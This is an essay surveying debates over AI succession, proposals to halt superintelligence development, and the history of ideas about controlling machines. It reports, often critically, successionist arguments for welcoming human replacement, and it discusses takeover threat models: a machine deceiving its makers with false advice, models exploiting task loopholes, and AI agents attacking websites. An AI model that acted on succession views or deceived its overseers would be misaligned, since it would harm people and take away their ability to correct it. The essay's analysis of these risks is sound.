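The plainest argument that succession is inevitable comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who pioneered reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. He received the Turing Award, computer science's highest award, in March 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that year (*Richard Sutton*), he argued that humanity has no government or shared point of view that could settle how the world is run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He concluded from these premises that succession is coming, either to AI or to humans augmented by it.

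The two premises about research are the strongest, and each new generation of AI models makes them more plausible. The premise about government gives Sutton's conclusion less support than it needs, because countries can agree to hold back a particular technology without agreeing on much else, as they have done with biological weapons. The premise about power describes a tendency with many exceptions. Physicists, for example, seldom run countries, and Moravec expected human voters to keep much cleverer machines in check for decades. Sutton's conclusion also allows for augmented humans, so someone could accept it and still expect people of some kind to be in charge.

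Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected much fiercer resistance. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he forecast that the great political question of this century would be whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intellects. Cosmists would want to build them, almost as a religious duty, while Terrans would want to forbid them and would have to attack before the machines grew too strong. He thought the war could kill billions of people. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists himself, but his forecast troubled him. There is little evidence that such a war will happen, and most political disputes come nowhere near war. Still, he identified a danger in successionism that is missing from Sutton's reasoning, which is that people who believe their opponents would accept human extinction have a motive to strike first.

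Even if succession were certain, it would not follow that anyone should welcome it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, tried to use thermodynamics to argue that it would. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes him as writing that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more energy, and that e/acc aims to help this along. But this is at most a claim about what is likely, and people have no duty to help a process such as rusting just because it is likely.

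If succession is inevitable, nobody has a duty to prevent it, but that is no reason to hasten it. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so people would still have plenty to decide even if he is right that it will come. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him going further, saying that machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

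### Whether the world would be better

The philosopher Derek Shiller has made the most careful case that succession would be good, and his argument does not depend on it being inevitable. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) assumes that people will one day be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait they like, including consciousness and a capacity for joy, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

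Most of us think it wrong to make future generations far worse off for a small gain now, even though our choices also change who will be born, so that the people who suffer would not otherwise have existed. Shiller argued that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we ought to make future generations far better off when this takes only a small sacrifice from us. Land, energy and materials are limited, so if artificial creatures could use them to live much better lives than humans do, he thought the decent thing would be to let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

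He did not want anyone killed or forced. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He left people free to have children, and did not say it would be wrong for humanity to continue.

Shiller answered three objections. Some philosophers hold that struggle and imperfection make a life better. He replied that designers could give artificial creatures whatever amount of both is best for them, which is unlikely to be exactly the amount humans have. Others might suggest using medicine to improve humans instead. He replied that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing an old design, and that human bodies would still need a great deal of food and space. Others might want to keep humans for the sake of variety. He thought artificial creatures could be more varied than people, and that a few small human communities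 could remain if that was not enough. With this concession he is no longer strictly defending extinction, but most of what people object to would still happen.

Shiller conceded that readers could treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could reasonably reject the claim that replacement would do us little harm. Many people want grandchildren, and want somebody to go on speaking their language and visiting their graves. Losing that hope would harm them even if they lived out their lives in comfort. Shiller regards such attachments as a bias, but people can still be badly hurt when they are disappointed.

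His assumption about design matters even more, because it requires that someone has solved the control problem. People who cannot decide what their machines will be like cannot make them happy or kind. So even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to welcome whatever machines competition between companies happens to produce. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then treating the succession we would get by default as good.

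Some successionists value a single quantity, such as intelligence or the capture of energy, rather than good lives. A reader of the critique *Alignment and succession* agreed that people should distrust any formula that ranks a uniform cloud of gas above everything else, but added that replacing every human with a copy of the chatbot Claude 3 Opus would be successionism that maximised nothing. That is a fair point, though it remains unclear why anyone would want such a replacement.

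People can also want artificial descendants for reasons that don't require replacing humans. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the legal scholar John Danaher argued that making them could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our deaths.

### Whether resistance is unjust

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page was happy for digital minds to take charge. When Musk objected, Page accused him of "speciesism", a term from animal ethics for giving less weight to a being's interests merely because it belongs to another species.

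Max Tegmark told the story in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), where Page argues that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and will almost certainly turn out well if people leave it free. In 2023 The New York Times placed the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, also published in 2023, places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. The two men may have argued more than once. The date matters because only a quarrel in 2013 could have helped to prompt Musk's public warnings.

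The wording is also uncertain. Tegmark spells the insult "specieist", and nobody seems to have written it down at the time. None of these accounts comes from Page. Musk has had reason to repeat the story, since he later started an AI company that competes with Google. But Tegmark published his version years before that rivalry began, and he presented Page's reasons with some sympathy. The exchange very probably took place in roughly these terms.

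Page would be partly right if machines can suffer or enjoy their lives, since it would be a prejudice to ignore this because they are made of silicon. But taking their interests seriously does not require letting them replace humanity. Opponents of racism do not ask any group to die out in favour of a happier one, and people can object to being replaced without thinking that their replacements are worthless.

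Moravec welcomed succession without thinking that machines had any right to it. He mocked "human chauvinists" for thinking that a genetically improved human was better than a robot. Yet in his 1994 essay he saw little wrong with keeping very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because designers could build them to enjoy it.

Sutton's objection to control is more personal. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reprints parts of an essay on successionists, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. They would not, but they also would not send a child with unknown powers and no upbringing into the world. Patel suggested that people should give AI good values, as they try to do with children, and pointed out that kinship does not guarantee such values, since the Nazis were human. Sutton asked whether there are any values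 that everyone can agree on. There may be none, but parents teach their children honesty without settling that question.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson compared AIs to people who may one day settle in space. He argued that both are our descendants, so evolution gives us no general reason to prefer one over the other before either exists. He allowed for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's, an exception that, applied to AI, would cover nearly everyone who has children.

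### Successionists in 2025 and 2026

Sutton remains the most eminent defender of the view. At a conference in Los Angeles, he called AI the universe's inevitable next big step and said that people should embrace it with courage and pride (Sutton, 2026, *The future of AI*). According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", though he thought superintelligent agents were still several decades away.

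In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox reports that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch carrying it, and asked whether another torch might carry it further. A researcher from a large AI company said over drinks that he could accept human extinction because the human spirit would live on in AIs, which have learned from human text.

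It is hard to judge how many people agree. Vox calls the view highly influential and counts the investor Marc Andreessen among its supporters because he named e/acc thinkers as his "patron saints". But in a manifesto that Kulveit quotes, Andreessen wrote that people will always be the masters of technology, which is close to the opposite of successionism. People can want AI developed quickly without wanting it to replace humanity. Attendance is also weak evidence of agreement, since one of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, had come to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

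Several guests were transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of humanity going by improving it, for example with longer lives, brain implants or copies of minds on computers. Musk has said he founded his brain implant company, Neuralink, to help people merge with AI. Transhumanism differs from succession in that the person is supposed to survive, as in Bernal's scheme for "mechanical man". *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead.

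In practice it may be hard to separate merging with machines from being succeeded by them. A biologist at Faggella's symposium favoured merging but expected only a select group to make the transition, which for everyone else would be succession. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon who copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer while the patient stays awake. But he thought uploaded minds would then trade memories until each consisted mostly of other people's memories and the idea of a continuing person lost its meaning.

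Kulveit thinks successionism is false, but he is more interested in why it spreads. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Many are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, and nobody likes to be on the losing side of history. A story in which replacement is noble and unstoppable relieves all these tensions. He adds that chatbots may spread such ideas themselves, since some win people's attention by claiming to be conscious.

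Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and it fits some successionists better than others. Moravec told Platt that he had been obsessed with artificial life since early childhood, long before he had any warnings to explain away. A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that belief in AI catastrophe could be explained the same way, by the thrill of holding a momentous secret. Kulveit replied that successionism helps nobody to predict or do anything, that almost no philosophers endorse it, and that in ethics clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on his view that the arguments for successionism are bad, and Shiller's argument, at least, needs an answer on its merits.

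### Experience and consent

Most arguments for welcoming succession fail if the successors feel nothing. A universe full of machines with no experiences would contain no joy and nobody to appreciate the machines' discoveries, as in George Eliot's 1879 story. When Sutton told Jacobin, in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that our consciousness "can go on without meat humans", he assumed that machines would be conscious.

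Minsky dismissed this objection, writing that every supposed proof that machines cannot be conscious rests on an unstated assumption of some magical spark with no detectable properties. Moravec asked how anyone could prove that a robot was not conscious if it seemed to be and claimed to be. Shiller reasoned that if artificial parts could do everything neurons do, there would be considerable pressure to think that a system built from them has experiences like ours.

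These are good replies to the claim that machines can never be conscious, but poor replies to the claim that we cannot yet tell, a doubt that Shiller himself called very reasonable. Being unable to prove that a machine lacks consciousness is not evidence that it is conscious. The stakes are also unequal, because humanity could wait and still hand over to machines later, but could not undo a handover to machines that lacked consciousness.

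Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that succession against their wishes would come about mainly through force or trickery. Successionists often answer that it should be voluntary. Sutton told Patel that nobody should impose such changes on people. Moravec said that people would choose to buy better and better robots, but in the same interview he compared himself and others like him to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and said that progress is "inflicted on people". Succession cannot be inevitable if people are free to refuse it, and buying a robot to clean the house does not imply consent to human extinction.

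A better reply is that every generation shapes the future without asking those who come after it. That is true, but earlier generations left successors who could change course. Kulveit does not rule out that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to machines, but objects to our making that choice for them now. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, objects more strongly. He told Jacobin that what Page and Sutton want is "playing dice with humanity's future" and should be a crime.

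## The view that advanced AI must be stopped

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted with alarm a passage from Moravec's *Robot* about the marsupials of South America, which nearly all died out after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. Moravec expected that robots in a completely free market would displace humans in a similar way, by bidding up the price of energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Joy concluded that people should not build such robots.

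### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb goes off only once, but one robot can become many. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group could cause mass destruction, on purpose or by accident.

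Joy considered two other remedies. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who went. Defensive shields, such as a proposed immune system of tiny machines, might malfunction and attack the living things they were supposed to protect. This left relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. The United States had realised that such weapons are hard to develop but easy to copy, so developing them would arm its enemies. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The precedent shows that a great power can give up a weapon out of self-interest. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards.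 Joy expected verification to be harder still for technologies with large civilian markets, and accepted that people would lose some privacy to it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. But in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he argued that banning a whole field would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist think tank, was harsher. Its *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero and warned that a partial ban would disarm only responsible people.

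These replies identify a weakness in Joy's argument. If anyone with the right knowledge can build a technology, that makes it very dangerous, but it also makes a ban very hard to enforce.

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, thought Joy had overlooked existing social restraints on technology. In the 1950s futurists had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, regulation and treaties greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. They also thought worries about robots were premature because robots could not learn in any significant way, a judgement that has aged badly. Their point about social restraint has held up better, though such restraint depends on people like Joy raising the alarm.

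### From a pause to a prohibition

In 2014 and 2015 neither Hawking nor Musk asked anyone to stop developing AI. But in March 2023, although he was starting his own AI company, Musk signed Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. The letter eventually gathered over 31,000 signatures. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on sale.

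Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, thought this was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he called for governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI, with no exceptions for militaries. In September 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. *Book Review*, by a sympathetic reader, explains that the title leaves out a condition, and that the book's claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably" to that claim.

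On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek, who in 2014 had joined Hawking in asking only for research and attention, also signed. By 2026 the statement had over 134,000 signatures.

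The institute also polled Americans, and 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who did not endorse the status quo, including the undecided, as an opponent of the race. The 64%, still a clear majority, is the better measure of support for the statement.

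On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Their evidence includes AI agents' attacks on government websites and warnings from company leaders, including Musk's warning that AI could destroy civilisation. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*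 notes that people could still use existing products if the suit succeeded.

### The argument for a halt

People who want advanced AI stopped argue first that nobody can yet make a superintelligent system safe. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An AI's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts up to trillions of numbers, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably work out from those numbers how the system will behave in a new situation. Developers have also failed at much easier tasks. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models still exploit loopholes in the tasks they are set.

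The argument also holds that people could not correct a failure. According to the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, researchers must align an AI, meaning get it to want what people want, before it is powerful enough to kill them. The alignment must then hold once the AI has that power, in conditions nobody has been able to test. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to a spacecraft that went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The likely cause was propellant that leaked into the feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could learn from the loss and build another probe, but nobody would be left to try again after losing a war with a superintelligence.

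The next step in the argument is that a company or country that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Leaders who fear the outcome therefore keep going, and Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. There is some evidence of voluntary restraint. After Florida asked a court in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, as Hindustan Times reports. In October the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX backed an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Their support fits the argument, since companies in a race would be expected to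 prefer a slowdown that binds everyone. On this view, states must impose the halt if only they can bind everyone.

The case for stopping advanced AI depends most on the premise that failure is irreversible. Early steam boilers were unsafe too, and manufacturers competed to sell them, but people survived the explosions and improved the design. The other premises alone would support only the kind of regulation applied to any dangerous industry, but even modest doubt about safety becomes alarming when failure can't be undone. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that a fairly easy problem could still be fatal if a developer rushed ahead before solving it.

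It is also the premise with the least direct evidence. The attacks on websites cited in the San Francisco suit show that developers do not fully control their systems, but people recovered from those attacks. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, disputes how much follows from having only one try. A comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes him as expecting experiments, including failed ones, to teach researchers a lot about alignment. He and Yudkowsky can both be right, since engineers can learn a lot from tests and still face a final step that no test covers. They disagree about how different that step would be from the tests. If AI becomes more capable gradually and weaker systems fail in similar ways first, earlier lessons should carry over, and the case for a halt is much weaker.

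Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, because nuclear power regulators guard against far smaller risks. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Those are opinions rather than measured accident rates, and most respondents gave a lower figure. But even a 1% chance of killing everyone would be a strong reason to wait, if waiting worked and its drawbacks were not too great.

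### How long a halt would last

People who want to stop AI differ on how long the stop should last. Some want a temporary pause that ends on a set date, some want a ban that lasts until certain conditions are met, and others want to give up the technology permanently.

| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Research into technologies judged too dangerous | No end stated | Permanent relinquishment |
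| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Temporary pause |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Techniques and understanding are far better | Conditional ban |
| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Conditional ban |
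| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Large training runs and related research | A record of success in alignment, and controls on misuse | Conditional ban |
| San Francisco suit, November 2026 | New models from five companies | No date, but the complaint is about lack of control | Closest to a conditional ban |

The argument for a halt best supports a conditional ban. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, there is little reason to think that a six-month pause would be enough. But this is a claim about what people can do now, so it does not justify giving up the technology for ever, as the people of *Erewhon* gave up their machines. Russell denied that the October 2025 statement was a ban in the usual sense, and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

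In practice the difference may be small. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how much public support is enough, and a few determined sceptics could block consensus indefinitely. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more specific. They want an alignment field with years of success behind it, which they expect could take decades.

### Enforcement and rival states

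Kurzweil's warning about driving research underground applies less to today's AI than it did to nanotechnology. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The present campaign depends on advanced AI being something that very few can build, unlike the technologies Joy feared, which anyone could build in secret.

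The draft treaty therefore regulates computing. It would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. Anyone who owned more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored buildings.

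Better algorithms would erode the treaty's limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it would be 27 times smaller, and inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 16 chips would have to look for the equivalent of less than one. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do. This ban would limit knowledge, as Joy proposed, and Kurzweil's objection would apply to it too, since an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

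Timing is also a problem. Scher and colleagues believed their plan would work if states adopted it in 2025. They warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, states would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads one of the groups behind the San Francisco suit, told CBS News that companies are already handing this research over to AI, which would make the treaty as drafted too weak if he is right.

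Both sides agree that one country stopping alone would achieve little. The San Francisco suit has this problem because a Californian court cannot stop a Chinese laboratory. MIRI proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, with inspections, protection for whistleblowers and freedom for each side to use its own intelligence services. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* had proposed a council of fifteen countries that could order a surprise inspection by majority vote. In the November version, the council starts with two members who must both agree, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Those terms make cheating easier, though great powers may prefer them.

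As a last resort, the treaty would let members attack a facility that was building superintelligence. MIRI argues that frightened states might attack even without a treaty, and that a treaty would give them other options to try first and rules to follow. This argument is persuasive when the target is a small country or a private group, but a threat to attack a nuclear-armed state is either not credible or itself a catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and suggest starting with information sharing and hotlines between officials.

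### What a halt would cost

Kurzweil asked whether people with cancer should be told that researchers had cancelled their treatments because someone might misuse the same technology. The Extropy Institute counted ordinary deaths from disease and ageing as a slow extinction that technology could end. Supporters of a halt reply that it would still allow most of what patients need. The MIRI treaty would let people keep using existing models and exempt specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) likewise argues against superintelligence and proposes what to build instead.

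Specialised systems could still find cures during a halt, but a more capable general system might find some that they miss. Those cures would come too late for people who died during a halt of several decades. Supporters often present a halt as the choice that humanity can reverse. This is largely true for humanity as a whole, but not for those people.

A halt would also give governments new powers to monitor computers and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first obedient superintelligence. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that somebody could make a superintelligence obey, and advocates of a halt say nobody yet knows how to do that.

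## The view that advanced AI is dangerous but can be controlled

In 2014 and 2015 Hawking and Musk asked for research and oversight. Those requests make most sense if machines might take over and people could learn to prevent it while continuing to build them. People who hold this view largely agree with supporters of a halt about the danger, but they think researchers can solve the control problem and want it solved before anyone builds a machine more capable than its makers.

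Robert Fano, who directed a large computer project at MIT, said in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* in 1964 that stopping computer technology would be like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that people should build dams to control the flow. Dams work because engineers understand water, and much of the argument over AI is about whether anyone will understand the machines that well in time to control them.

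### Turing's two talks

Alan Turing gave two talks in 1951 that mention machines overtaking people. He gave one, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. In the passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Turing says that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He says machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage.

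He proposed no remedy there. In the other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments". He thought that even if this kept the machines subservient, people would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Turing was joking in places, but he took seriously the possibility that machines might supersede us. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* presents these remarks as satire because he cited *Erewhon*, a satirical novel, said the pig or the rat might supersede us too, and called the prospect "remote". But his full phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he expected the danger to arrive within a thousand years if it came at all. He also said that nobody worries about pigs and rats because their intelligence has hardly increased, whereas the danger from machines was much closer. The AI researcher Yorick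 Wilks leaves out both the pigs and the word "remote" when quoting the talk, which makes Turing sound more alarmed than he was (Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

However, he did not explain why machines cleverer than people would use their cleverness to take control.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener filled much of that gap without assuming that machines would want power. He lectured on the subject in Chicago in December 1959 and published the lecture in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He wrote that people had used this belief to dismiss Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control.

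His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It chose moves by scoring factors such as how many pieces it had and how freely they could move. After a series of games, it adjusted the weight of each factor to fit the positions that had led to wins. It could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of this.

Wiener worried mainly about speed. A machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, so people may learn that something has gone wrong too late to stop it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient falls over. An off switch is of little use if the operator does not know when to press it, and a machine can cause this problem by being faster than its operator, even if it is no more intelligent.

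His other worry was that people might give a machine the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener thought armies would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but destroy the country.

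The two worries are most serious together, because people can correct a badly instructed machine if they notice in time, and a fast machine is safe if its goal is exactly right. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire". In 2014 Stuart Russell made much the same point in "Of Myths and Moonshine", his reply to Jaron Lanier.

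Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He wrote that owners want slaves to be both clever and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This comparison is weaker, because slaves had wishes of their own before anyone enslaved them, while a machine need not have any wishes that its makers did not cause.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main passage, in which he says that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". Except when it malfunctions, he argues, a machine puts out only what has been put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

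This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, but it does not answer the example of the bottle factory. The factory has no will either, and it makes too many bottles because it carries out its owner's instruction. The trouble could start with what Samuel calls "subsidiary intentions," because a programmer who specifies a goal and a way of deriving further goals may not know what the further goals will be.

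Wiener took up the objection in *God and Golem, Inc* (Wiener), a short book whose preface is dated August 1963. He accepted that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's intelligence. But if Samuel had foreseen everything the program would learn to do, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a considerable time it beat him "rather consistently". Wiener conceded that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again after instruction and practice. The example shows that programmers can fail to predict what their programs will do and still regain control, as Samuel did.

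The book also argues that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and changing course, so mistakes in the original plan matter less. They lose that chance with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree. He thought "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, were useful against dangers that engineers already understood but of very little value against ones that nobody had recognised. For machine translation, he recommended having an expert human translator correct the machine and teach it, as a schoolteacher would.

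In an interview with U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, Wiener said that people could keep machines under control if they used them to extend their own powers and did not leave every decision to the machines. If machines ever became smarter than people, he said, the result would be suicide rather than assassination. He thought nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build computers, but that people could hold off on using a new invention, as they had with some weapons.

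Samuel never accepted Wiener's warning. He called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962). In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He admitted that computers had advanced much further than Wiener expected in 1952, and thought this would have greatly increased Wiener's fears.

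Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about machines than their exchange suggests. In the same comments, Samuel approvingly quoted Wiener's remark that the danger from machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will. Samuel concluded that critics should blame people rather than computers, while Wiener concluded that people should be very careful what they asked computers to do. Wiener had held this view since at least 1949, when he wrote in an essay for The New York Times that machines would do what we ask of them, which may not be what we ought to ask. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the newspaper's editor rejected two drafts of the essay.

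### Good's docile machine

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes in the Second World War, was much more eager to build such machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected an intelligence explosion.

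I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would already have to trust it. A machine that was not docile could give false advice, and people, being less intelligent, might not notice. The plan could still work if the first such machine were only slightly more intelligent than its makers, because they could check much of what it told them.

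Good had been more specific about the goal in 1959. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how. Late in life he lost his optimism. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the documentary film-maker James Barrat quotes an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would stop people from keeping control.

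### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Musk recommended that August, combines these ideas into one argument. It begins with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl would be a great help around the nest and set off to find an egg. One sparrow suggests learning to tame owls first. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and that they can work out the taming later. The few who stay behind to study taming find it very difficult without an owl to practise on.

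Bostrom's first premise, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and that skill does not determine what the goal is. A superintelligence's only final goal could in principle be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Some philosophers would object that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is good and therefore want it. Bostrom can reply that a machine might understand human morality perfectly and still not care about it, as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it.

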